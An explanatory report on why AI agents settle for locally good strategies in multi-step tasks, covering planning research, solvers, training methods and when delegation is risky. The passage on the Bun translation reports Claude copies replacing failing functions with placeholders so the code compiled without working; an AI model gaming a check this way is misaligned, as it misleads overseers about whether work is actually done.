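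A purely greedy strategy doesn't explain the results from stronger models. In AlgoWorlds, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always found the optimal assignment of jobs to vehicles, even though choosing the cheapest vehicle for each job can lead to a poor plan.

### What success at long goals requires

A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also limits how short-sighted a successful agent can be. The agent receives goals made of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment is fully visible, with finitely many states and unchanging rules, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

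An observer can then use the agent's choices alone to work out P, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals with up to 11 subgoals and 0.11 for goals with up to 51. So an agent that is better at long goals has a policy that contains a more accurate *world model*, or set of predictions about what actions lead to.

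In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent can aim for the door to open at most 3 times in 10 pulls, or more than 3 times. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome, so an observer can narrow down the probability by changing the number 3.

A second theorem covers agents whose goals depend only on what happens immediately after their next action. Such an agent can be perfect at its goals even though its choices reveal nothing about the size of these probabilities, so it doesn't need a world model.

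Together, the theorems mean that an agent can't be reliably good at a wide range of long goals without information about the consequences of its actions, but an agent that fails may still have this information. Richens and colleagues note that the first theorem shows that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent that succeeds at a single task has a world model. An agent that has memorized "invest twice, then harvest twice" earns 80 in the four-period firm and may know nothing else about running firms. Nor does the first theorem cover settings where part of the state is hidden, as it is in most of the business simulations.

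### Losing track of the situation

Lookahead helps only if the agent can correctly predict what each action will do. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested 12 models on tasks in which a single error in tracking the state can ruin the answer. In one, the model has to put a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. Depending on the model, accuracy fell to 50% when the shortest solution reached 19 to 31 swaps. Of the puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% on their own and 76% to 94% with an exact solver.

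This puzzle separates poor tracking of the row from short-sighted choice, because a greedy rule is optimal. Swapping any two neighbours in the wrong order always brings the row one swap closer to the target. A model that could apply this rule and keep track of the row would solve every puzzle without planning ahead.

Guo and colleagues explain the decline with an error rate that grows at each step. For GPT-4o, their fitted rate is 2% plus 0.1 percentage points per step, so it reaches 4% by step 20. The chance of d steps without an error is then at most about

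exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

The chance of making no errors falls to 50% at about 22 steps. With a constant error rate of 2%, that would take about 35 steps. For a 95% chance of no errors, the limit is about two steps.

The cause of the growing error rate is less certain. Guo and colleagues attribute it to attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text, spreading over more words as the text grows. But the spread they measured accounts for only about 11% of the increase their formula needs. Spread and errors also both grow with length, so they would be correlated even if one didn't cause the other.

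The range of 19 to 31 steps isn't a general limit on language models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked for the running total of a sequence of those words. GPT-5, which Guo and colleagues didn't test, could add up 2,176 numbers in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. This task is easier, since the state is one number and the order of the additions doesn't matter. Small improvements in accuracy per step also let a model complete many more steps. With a constant error rate of 1% per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. With an error rate of 0.1%, it has the same chance of completing 693.

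Models may also choose short-sightedly because they track future positions poorly. If a model predicts each move correctly 90% of the time, it will predict the board six moves ahead correctly only about half the time. The four-in-a-row study suggests that models may have learned to ignore such unreliable predictions, which would make their myopia sensible. Researchers could test this by giving a model the exact future positions. If the model still ignored them, unreliable prediction couldn't fully explain its myopia.

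### What training rewards

Language models first learn by predicting the next word in existing text, which could teach them to repeat whatever came before. The frequency bias in small Gemma models fits this idea. In a related result, Sinha and colleagues found that the more errors they planted in the record of a model's earlier answers, the more mistakes it made on the hundredth turn. Larger models were affected too. The researchers suggest that learning to predict likely text causes this, but they didn't test that explanation. Qwen3 models that could think before answering didn't show the effect, so next-word training is probably a weak explanation for failures in current reasoning models.

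Developers then train models by reinforcement learning, where the difficulty is *credit assignment*, or working out which actions were responsible for the final result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the subject, calls this the core bottleneck and says that it gets worse as tasks become more complex. One widely used method, GRPO, gives every action in a run the same credit, as *GraphHCA* (2026) explains. In simplified form, the credit is the run's return minus the average return of a group of runs. In the four-period firm, a group of four runs could look like this:

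| Run | Return | Credit for each action |
|---|---|---|
| Invest twice, then harvest twice | 80 | +30 |
| Harvest, invest, invest, harvest | 50 | 0 |
| Harvest every time | 40 | −10 |
| Invest once, then harvest | 30 | −20 |

In the last run, the first investment was correct and stopping there was the mistake, but both choices get −20. The successful runs can correct this over many groups.

But suppose the group contains no run with two investments. If one run always harvests and the other three each invest once, the returns are 40, 30, 30 and 30. Every action in the always-harvesting run gets +7.5, and every action in the others gets −2.5. Training then pushes the model towards the local optimum. Assigning credit more precisely wouldn't help, because no run earned the bonus.

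Finer credit improves results. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole run with credit for single steps. With models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, it had higher average success rates than the comparison methods on household and shopping tasks. *Self-Credit* (2026) gives extra weight to the steps that the model cites as important, and it beat other training methods on search and research tasks. But higher success rates don't show that the models' early choices became less short-sighted. It is still a conjecture that coarse credit makes the strongest models short-sighted.

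A capable model may settle for a locally good strategy because developers reward too many short or easily checked tasks. This is plausible, since a model trained only on tasks lasting a few steps never loses reward for ignoring what comes later. Testing it would require training two copies of a model on tasks that differ only in length.

### Pursuing a different goal

A model may also make a good choice for a different goal than the one the evaluator has in mind. In the four-period firm, always harvesting is the only plan that earns money in every period. A manager told only to "keep the firm healthy" could reasonably choose it. A clearer instruction should correct this kind of mistake.

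But unclear goals can't explain all poor results in business simulations. Asking for growth in the battery game only slightly raised the composite scores of GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models also finished CEO-Bench with less money than they started with, even though its goal was clear.

Training could also give a model a goal that isn't in the prompt, such as keeping its reasoning short. Guo and colleagues tested this on their swapping puzzles. Encouraging longer reasoning raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points, and telling the model the correct number of swaps raised it by 3.6 to 6.9. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 solutions of the right length raised its accuracy by 0.9 points. If the models could solve the puzzles but tended to stop early, these changes should probably have helped more. But Guo and colleagues trained only one small model, and a tendency toward short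 answers could still matter in tasks that are easier to track.

### Which explanation fits which failure

The explanations fit different failures, and some failures have more than one likely cause.

| Failure | Most likely explanation | Main reason for thinking so |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 works out which button to press and presses another | Habits from training | The calculation was right, and rewarding new buttons in training increased exploration |
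| A greedy agent follows attractive links to dead ends | Short-sighted choice | Looking two steps ahead more than halved the rate of traps |
| GPT-5.6 Sol has the facts but submits a feasible plan that isn't the best | Too little exact calculation | On other planning problems, it came close to the optimum when it could run code |
| GPT-5.4 runs a lending firm into bankruptcy | Losing track of the situation | It cited a cash balance more than ten times the real one |
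| GPT-5 puts the old battery first | A different goal, at least in part | The prompt named no goal, and total profit was relatively high |

The causes are also hard to separate for GPT-5.4. It rarely took any action, so its wrong figure may result from passivity as much as poor memory. Giving it the correct balance every month would show which mattered more.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure to get permits after a warning is harder to explain. Applying for them needed no lookahead, and ignoring the fines served no obvious goal. The remaining explanations are a habit from training or a weakness in how the model turns its reasoning into action, but a single run can't show which is right.

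## What brings models closer to the best strategy?

If a model chooses badly because it judges each step on its own, making it look ahead should help. If it has the facts but miscalculates, a program could do the calculation. Researchers have tried both approaches, as well as further training and newer models.

### Looking ahead before each move

FLARE, the planning method that Wang and colleagues propose as a cure for greedy reasoning, wraps a search program around the model. Before each move, the agent goes through these steps:

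1. A language model proposes a short list of actions.
2. The program simulates what could follow, up to three steps ahead.
3. A language model compares the simulated futures and scores them.
4. The program passes each score back to the actions that led to it, then takes the first action with the best record.
5. It plans again from the new state.

The program can't simulate everything, so it uses a rule much like UCB to decide which action to try next. It picks the action with the highest value of

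Q(s, a) + c · √( ln N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1) )

Here Q(s, a) combines the scores so far for action a in state s, N(s) is the number of simulations that passed through the state, and N(s, a) is how many of those took the action. The constant c sets how strongly the program favours actions it has rarely tried.

Wang and colleagues tested FLARE on knowledge-graph questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three question sets, averaged over four models and two agent designs.

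| Strategy | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 |
| Simple lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

With FLARE, the small model Llama 3.1 8B beat GPT-4o in five of six comparisons and was 0.1 points behind in the other, when GPT-4o worked one step at a time. FLARE fell into a myopic trap on its first step 17.8% of the time, compared with 55.6% for greedy choice. Its remaining failures came mostly from searching too little, going in circles or stopping too early.

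Planning again after every move limits the damage from an inaccurate score. On household tasks, FLARE, which replans this way, succeeded 77.8% of the time, compared with 73.5% for a similar search that committed to its whole plan.

FLARE needs a way to simulate the future and a reliable way to score it. In a knowledge graph, the simulation is exact because the program can look up where each link leads, but a shop manager would have to predict what customers and competitors will do. Looking three steps ahead is enough to find the best plan in the four-period firm. If the bonus came only after a fourth investment, the scorer would have to give investing a high score before it brought in any money. Wang and colleagues tested only Llama and GPT-4o models, so their results don't show how much FLARE would add to a current reasoning model.

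### Solving recurring decisions in advance

A support agent meets the same situations repeatedly, so someone can work out the best move for each beforehand. In October 2026, Vatsa and Eiers used this idea to take most decisions away from the model. They call the resulting agent a *Bellman language model*.

Simple rules first convert past conversations into states. For phone support, a state records the kind of problem, whether the phone works yet, anything that prevents a fix, and the next check to make. Counting outcomes in these conversations gives the probabilities. A standard algorithm then finds the policy that minimizes the expected number of customer turns.

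During a live conversation, a controller converts each message into a state and sends the solved move for that state without calling the model. The model writes a reply only when the state doesn't determine one, for example when a customer asks where to find a setting.

The phone example with three possible faults shows how the solution works.

| Check | Chance of a fault | Customer turns | Faults found per turn |
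|---|---|---|---|
| Roaming | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Airplane mode | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Network setting | 0.50 | 2 | 0.25 |

Making the checks in this order takes 21 turns over the eight past cases, the fewest of any order. Three customers have only the roaming fault and finish after one turn, another finishes after two, and the four with the wrong network setting need all four turns (3 + 2 + 16 = 21). Asking about roaming last is especially slow, because the three customers who have only that fault then wait four turns each. Ranking checks by faults found per turn always gives the best order when there is a single fault, but only approximates it when there are several.

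Skipping a check does more harm than doing the checks in a poor order. An agent that never asks about roaming can't help six of the eight customers. On a real test task with these three faults, Qwen3.8-27B never asked whether the customer was travelling and handed the case to a human.

### What the controller gained in phone support

The full test has 14 checks, and language models play the customers. On the last of three sets of 114 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B solved 29% on its own and 96% as a Bellman language model, with 93% fewer model calls. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 96% on its own and 98% with the controller. Vatsa and Eiers ran more comparisons on an earlier set:

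| Agent | Tasks solved (of 114) | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 31 | 18.4 |
| Qwen with longer reasoning | 62 | 18.7 |
| Qwen with the solved checklist in its prompt | 69 | 23.1 |
| Qwen with longer reasoning and the checklist | 103 | 19.5 |
| Controller without a model | 90 | 0 |
| Controller with Qwen | 102 | 4.9 |
| Controller with Qwen and longer reasoning | 112 | 0.76 |
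| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 111 | 17.0 |
| Controller with Claude Opus 5.5 | 113 | 0.61 |

Combining a checklist with longer reasoning helped Qwen about as much as the controller did, but did not reduce the number of model calls. The controller cut the cost of an Opus conversation from $0.43–0.49 to $0.01–0.02.

These results provide little evidence about optimal planning, because the controller still solved 97 tasks when it made the checks in a random order. Most of the gain came from making every check and not giving up early. Although the controller ordered its checks to save customer turns, it didn't shorten conversations. On the last set, customers sent an average of 31.5 messages with the controller and 28.2 with Opus alone, because the controller asks for one check at a time.

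The controller also raised Qwen's score from 22 to 42 on 60 tasks that each included a type of fault missing from the training data. The list still included checks for these faults because the checks came from the company's troubleshooting guide.

The method works only if someone can list the possible moves, observe their outcomes and find states that recur. Grouping many conversations into one state can also hide differences that affect which move is best. Vatsa and Eiers prove a limit on the resulting loss. If the expected number of customer turns after any given move differs by at most ε between conversations in the same state, choosing the move that is best on average adds at most 2ε turns per decision. With an ε of 0.1 and ten decisions, a conversation would be at most two turns longer.

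Some tasks involve mostly writing rather than choosing. When Qwen worked on bugs in SymPy, a mathematics program, the state determined only 15–22% of its turns. The best version of the controller succeeded in 19 of 63 attempts, compared with 14 for Qwen alone, but the difference could be due to chance. A rule that stopped at the first passing test also succeeded in 19.

### Why rough estimates can be good enough

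A solver needs probabilities, but they often don't have to be accurate. Vatsa and Eiers give the example of a failed software test, which may indicate a real fault or a random glitch. Ignoring a real fault wastes two hours of a developer's time, withdrawing a good change wastes one hour, and asking a person to investigate takes a quarter of an hour either way. If b is the probability of a real fault, the expected time lost is 2b, 1 − b and 0.25 hours, respectively.

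Ignoring the failure is therefore best when b is below 0.125, asking a person is best when b is between 0.125 and 0.75, and withdrawing the change is best when b is above 0.75. An error in estimating b leads to the wrong decision only if it crosses one of these thresholds, as when the estimate is 0.8 and the true probability is 0.7. An estimate of 0.3 still leads to the right decision if the true probability is 0.5.

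This helps explain why a solver made better use of a model's estimates than the model did in the simulated coding task. A policy computed from Claude Opus 5.5's probability estimates took 29.9 minutes per task, the same as one computed from the true probabilities. Opus 5.5 averaged 33.0 minutes when it quickly chose each move itself, and the older Claude Opus 5 took 32.2 minutes after reasoning about each choice. The models thus took 8–10% longer than the computed policy when they chose for themselves. But Claude had also written the simulated task, including its probabilities, so its estimates may have been unusually good.

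A solver doesn't guarantee an advantage. On real test failures from the software maker Mozilla, the controller cost $14.16 per failure, while rerunning the test once and then asking a person cost $13.23. The difference was within the margin of error.

### Ordering stock with a solver

Order size matters a great deal in stock control, unlike the sequence of checks in phone support, which hardly matters. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) introduced InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 problems in which an agent places weekly orders for a single product for about a year. The agent starts with five observations of demand. Deliveries may arrive immediately, after four weeks, or after an unpredictable delay, and in the last case some never arrive.

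The score is the profit from sales minus the cost of holding stock, all divided by the profit from serving every customer at once with nothing left over. Negative scores count as 0. The best possible score is below 1 in many problems because the shop has no stock to sell until the first delivery.

In *SabreAgent*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated an upper limit and tested their own solver. The table combines their results with those from the original study and from Vatsa and Eiers.

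| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard ordering rule | 0.445 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 0.494 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, shown the rule's recommendation | 0.538 |
| One fixed stock level, chosen in hindsight | 0.589 |
| Solved policy from Vatsa and Eiers | 0.625 |
| SabreAgent | 0.631 |
| Upper limit with perfect foresight | 0.866 |

Vatsa and Eiers's policy beats every method on the benchmark's leaderboard. They say it beats every published method, but SabreAgent had scored slightly higher a month earlier. Both groups made some design choices after seeing results on the test problems, so their scores may be a little too high. The upper limit of 0.866 assumes knowledge of future demand and deliveries, so the difference between it and 0.631 isn't a true optimality gap.

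Better estimates and better decisions both helped. When Vatsa and Eiers used their estimates of demand and delivery times in the standard rule, its score rose from 0.445 to 0.531. Replacing the rule with their solved policy accounted for the rest of the gain.

A stronger model still did worse than the solver. On 60 randomly chosen problems, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.559 alone and 0.560 when it saw the standard rule's recommendation, while the solver's policy scored 0.598.

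SabreAgent uses a language model only before the test begins. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, estimated seasonal demand from product descriptions such as "winter coat". It also proposed an ordering rule with a cap, which prevents a lost delivery from triggering a huge replacement order. These contributions raised the score by only 0.014, and Liu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to ordinary statistics and operations research. When they let the same model adjust the weekly orders on 124 problems, results clearly improved in one of the six groups of problems and clearly worsened in another.

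### Running a proven exploration method

A solver can't find a bonus missing from its list of possibilities. *Posterior sampling* is an established way to explore the possibilities on that list. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses about how the task works and a probability for each. Before each run, it draws one hypothesis according to those probabilities. It acts throughout the run as if that hypothesis were true, then updates the probabilities.

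Suppose the manager of the four-period firm thinks there is a 20% chance that two investments bring a bonus. In about one run in five, the manager will act on that hypothesis, invest twice and learn whether the bonus exists. Occasional random investments would reveal the bonus in only about one run in 140.

*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) uses a language model for each part of this method. One call summarizes what the agent knows and how sure it is, another samples a hypothesis from the summary, and a third chooses actions that fit the hypothesis. The algorithm determines when each call happens, so no prompt has to tell the model to explore.

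With GPT-4o, this agent had lower regret than ordinary posterior sampling over 100 rounds of the five-button bandit that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used. This result depended on a high value of a setting that makes the generated hypotheses more random. At lower values, the model usually drew the hypothesis that favoured the button with the most successes so far, so it played almost greedily.

In another test, RiverSwim, the local optimum is to stay downstream for a reward of 0.005, while swimming upstream can lead to a reward of 1. Each stroke upstream succeeds only 35% of the time. The method failed with GPT-4o because the model couldn't keep its long summary up to date, but with the reasoning model o1-mini it did about as well as the original algorithm.

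Using the stronger model wasn't enough by itself. An agent that wrote itself advice after each run settled for the small reward with either model. An agent that saw all its past runs found the best policy in just over a quarter of trials with GPT-4o and did worse with o1-mini.

The method also beat other agent designs at guessing a three-digit code and at the word game Wordle, but planning failed again on a longer river. In a customer-service test, GPT-4o's initial list of possible causes sometimes left out the real one, and the method then had no clear advantage. Arumugam and Griffiths tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may handle larger problems.

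### Training on the result of the whole task

Training can change the model's own choices, so that it doesn't need a solver during the task. In August 2025, Dilkes and colleagues introduced MS-GRPO, a version of the training method GRPO for tasks with many steps. MS-GRPO gives the same credit to everything the model writes during a run. It calculates this credit by subtracting the group's average return from the run's return, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's returns. To save time, Dilkes and colleagues generate 100 runs but train on only 25, favouring those with unusually good or bad results.

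Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, separately on Snake and on Frozen Lake, where the player must cross a grid without falling into a hole. Each figure for the trained model is an average over eight training attempts.

| | Frozen Lake | Snake |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | −0.16 | −2.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 0.57 | −1.49 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, not trained on the task | 0.38 | −1.26 |
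| Small network built for Snake | – | 4.58 |

The small model overtook one 24 times its size on Frozen Lake. Some of that gain probably came from following instructions better, since only penalties for invalid moves can push a score in this game below zero. In Snake, the best of the eight attempts scored 0.45, far above the average but far below the purpose-built network. Dilkes and colleagues suspect that the model explored too little and that giving every step the same credit was too crude.

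Training also made the habit of eating apples in Snake hard to change. When told in the prompt that apples were now poisonous, the trained model that had played best did considerably worse than the untrained model.

Later methods divide credit among steps more finely and have raised success rates on longer tasks. Reinforcement learning can also make Gemma 2 explore more, and a memory of past games can help GPT-5 nano without any training.

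Copying a stronger model can work well too. Vatsa and Eiers trained Qwen3.8-27B on 207 successful phone-support conversations by Claude Opus 5.5. The trained model solved 100 of 114 tasks, up from 31, while the controller with Qwen solved 109. Training took about four and a half hours on one processor, but the trained model still made 17.6 calls per conversation. This approach also needs a stronger model to copy, whereas MS-GRPO needs only a score.

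### Newer models, longer reasoning and code

Baek gave four models released between November 2025 and July 2026 the same planning problems and let each run Python for up to an hour. In one group of problems, the task is to choose which queue of jobs each server works on. Each model wrote one program for each type of network, and the table shows how much more that program's policies cost, on average, than those of the best existing method.

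| Network | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 servers, 3 queues | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 servers, 2 queues | Queues grow without limit | 0.3% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| 2–7 servers, 6–21 queues | 5.8% | 2.6% | 0.2% | −5.0% |

Sol reached the exact optimum on the two small networks. The baselines for the large networks were existing policies from reinforcement learning, which Sol beat on average.

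Sol's programs solved the small networks by working backwards, using the approach behind the Bellman equation. For the large networks, they tuned a known scheduling rule by simulation. Baek found that an established version of that rule did equally well after similar tuning, so Sol had chosen and adjusted a good existing method rather than inventing a better one.

The wording of the task still mattered. Sol had solved the small queueing networks almost perfectly when the question was narrower. When Baek asked it for a single program to handle all kinds of queueing network, it wrote a general rule that performed 3% to 98% worse than the optimum on those small networks.

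More reasoning without code helps much more on some tasks than on others. It doubled Qwen3.8-27B's score in phone support and helped GPT-5 mini at tic-tac-toe, but it barely improved accuracy on the long swapping puzzles that Guo and colleagues used.

By mid-2026, the gap between models' strategies and the best ones had closed on several kinds of planning problem when the model had a full statement of the problem and could run code. The gap had narrowed in some tasks where models learn from repeated attempts, such as the procurement problems of Fish and colleagues. It was still wide on AlgoWorlds, where Xu and colleagues gave agents neither code nor an exact solver.

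Many business simulations also remain difficult for models. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents managed 20 vending sites with shared stock for 180 simulated days. Four of the five agents did worse than a rule-based stock-control program.

Baek didn't test models that choose every order themselves, and most of the week-by-week results on InventoryBench come from fast, cheap models. These studies therefore don't show how much of the improvement from GPT-5.1 to Sol would remain if the models had to decide one step at a time.

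## How far can a model be trusted with a multi-step task?

Before delegating a task to a model, a person needs to know whether the task is more like the planning problems that the best models now solve with code or the business simulations in which most of them still do poorly. They may not be able to tell from the model's work alone, because a locally good strategy can pass a careful inspection.

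### Why a weak strategy passes inspection

Suppose the owner of the four-period firm reviews the work of a manager who always harvests. The firm earned at least 30, as required. The plan is a local optimum, so the owner can check each choice in turn without finding one worth changing by itself. The accounts don't show the plan that earns 80. To find it, the owner would have to work out the alternatives, which is much of the job the owner wanted to delegate.

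Checking that the result breaks no rule also doesn't show whether it is optimal. In AlgoWorlds, nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's decisions were feasible, but fewer than half were optimal.

Steps that look fine separately can also work badly together. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Many copies of Claude worked at once. Within two minutes, one copy had set unfinished changes aside, another had brought set-aside changes back, and one had reset the files. Each command is ordinary for a programmer working alone, but these copies shared files and disrupted each other's work.

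Later, when the goal was to get every part of the program to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with placeholders, so the code compiled without doing what it was meant to do. Sumner noticed, and a new rule for the copies of Claude that reviewed the code ended the practice within a few hours.

A good overall result can hide a neglected component that matters later. The translated program passed Bun's entire test suite, but one number in it was still a placeholder, with a note to replace it later. The placeholder cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects reached that limit, which exposed an old error and made Bun crash. Similarly, a business can go without a cash reserve or an export permit without harm until it needs one.

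### What makes delegation riskier

Five features of a task affect how much a locally good strategy is likely to cost.

| Feature | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Each choice pays off by itself | Some choices pay off only in combination |
| Reversibility | Undoing a bad choice is cheap | A bad choice closes off later options |
| Feedback | Results arrive before the next similar choice | Results arrive after many more choices |
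| Objective | The prompt covers everything the owner cares about | The owner also cares about things the prompt leaves out |
| Checking | Someone can test the result or compare it with a solver's | Nobody can tell the best result from an acceptable one |

The features also affect each other, because fast feedback helps only when the choice is reversible. Suppose a pricing mistake costs a shop $1,000 a week. If the shop sees the effect after a week and corrects the price, it loses $1,000, but if it sees the effect only in the annual accounts, it loses $52,000. A firm that signs a two-year lease on the wrong warehouse, however, may discover the mistake in the first week and still pay for two years.

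Interaction can make even prompt and accurate feedback misleading, as when a single investment in the four-period firm earns nothing.

### Diagnosing difficult cases

AI systems have done very well on some multi-step tasks. In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses simulated patients step by step. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

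In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the design in an earlier version of the study. They turned 304 published cases into interactive ones. The player starts with a summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test the original doctors never ran, this model makes up a result that fits the case, so that a missing result can't serve as a hint. Physicians checked 508 of its answers and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

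Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if the patient's treatment would be largely the same under either. Each round of questions costs $300, the price of a visit, and tests cost what a large US health system charged in 2023.

MAI-DxO has one language model play five roles. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and their probabilities. The second picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks for mistakes such as invalid test names. The 2025 results measure how much this setup added to OpenAI's o3.

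| Player | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limiting costs | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, aiming for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

On its own, o3 was about as accurate as the cost-limiting version of MAI-DxO but spent more than three times as much. Since the same model could reach similar accuracy for about $5,450 less per case, o3's strategy was far from the best, even though it was right almost four times as often as the physicians. Its prompt called for enough tests to reach a diagnosis and didn't mention cost, so the extra spending may reflect the goal it was given.

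The newer results show a similar pattern. According to EconoTimes, a cost-limiting version of MAI-DxO scored 81% on the difficult cases at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the best scores came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that these stronger models accounted for much of the improvement, while MAI-DxO added to it.

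The physicians in the comparison were generalists working alone, but cases this hard usually go to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft didn't test. The simulation also doesn't show whether patients would recover better.

### Translating half a million lines of code

Sumner's translation of Bun was an even longer task. The original program had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on it at a time, and after 11 days the translation passed every test on six combinations of operating system and processor. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

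He first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide for converting Zig patterns into Rust, then tried it on three files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation and two others looked for faults. These reviewers didn't see the first copy's reasoning and were told to assume its code was wrong. Once all the files existed, the copies worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. On Linux alone, the test suite has about 60,000 tests, which make 1.39 million separate checks. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

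Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to rewrite it by hand. That may be optimistic, because such rewrites tend to overrun while the old program keeps gaining features. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, but outsiders can check parts of his account. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which suggests the new version was already in wide use. The translation introduced 19 known faults, including the placeholder, and Sumner says the team has fixed them all.

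This success shows that Claude found a feasible solution to an unusually demanding set of requirements, not that it found the best possible Rust program. Sumner asked for a close copy of the old design, and about 4% of the new code sits in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its protections against memory errors. A feasible solution was enough because the requirements covered most of what Bun's users need.

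### What these tasks had in common

The translation had nearly every feature in the lower-risk column. The old program was a complete reference, the compiler and the tests gave quick feedback, and Sumner could undo any change before release. Different copies of the model could also translate separate files at the same time, although fitting the parts together still produced thousands of errors.

Diagnosis had fewer of these advantages, since the system couldn't check its answer before committing to it. But each case had one correct answer, every question got an immediate reply, and no test in the simulation made a later one impossible. Choosing the test that best separates the leading diseases may therefore work well without much planning ahead, like the simple rule for ordering checks in phone support. This approach is riskier with real patients, because a biopsy can cause harm, results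 may take days, and the disease can get worse in the meantime. The study represents these harms and delays only roughly, through the price of each test.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. This evidence is early, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models. Reviewers also reject many papers by people, so it would help to know how human researchers do on the same assignment.

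The distinction fits Bun well, but it doesn't explain the business simulations. A firm's final bank balance is as easy to verify as a test result, yet most models in CEO-Bench still lost money. The timing of the check probably matters more. Claude could correct Bun's code after each test run, while a simulated manager learns the final balance only when it is too late to change anything. When deciding whether to delegate a task, it is useful to ask whether the agent can easily check its work while it can still change it.

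### Better than people, or close to the best?

"Good enough to delegate" can mean that a model does better than the people who would otherwise decide, or that it comes close to the optimum. A model can meet either standard and fail the other. Suppose two firms compare what a year of deliveries costs under three kinds of plan:

| | Current staff | Model | Optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | $1,200,000 | $1,100,000 | $800,000 |
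| Firm B | $810,000 | $830,000 | $800,000 |

In firm A, the model's plans cost $100,000 less than the staff's but 37.5% more than the optimum. In firm B, its plans are within 4% of the optimum, but the staff's are better.

Each firm can use the comparison with staff to decide whether to switch to the model. Firm A should switch if the model costs less to run than it saves. Firm B should switch only if the model also saves more than $20,000 in planning work. The firms can use the comparison with the optimum to decide whether to keep looking for a better method. Firm A could gain up to another $300,000 a year from a solver, so settling for a model because it beats the staff would be a costly mistake. Even a perfect solver would save firm B only $10,000 compared with its staff.

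The first standard depends on comparing the model with the right people. A hospital that would otherwise send a difficult case to a team of specialists learns little from comparing the model with one generalist. A firm should compare bad outcomes as well as averages, since a model that beats the staff in most years may still be a poor choice if it sometimes bankrupts the firm.

### A check before delegating

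A wholesaler that wants a model to set its weekly orders and prices can start by listing every part of the job, including those that bring in no immediate money, such as permits and a cash reserve. The model is most likely to neglect the parts that nobody has mentioned to it. For each part, the wholesaler should note how soon a mistake would show and whether anyone could undo it. It also needs to write down the goal, including how much stock and cash should remain at the end of the year.

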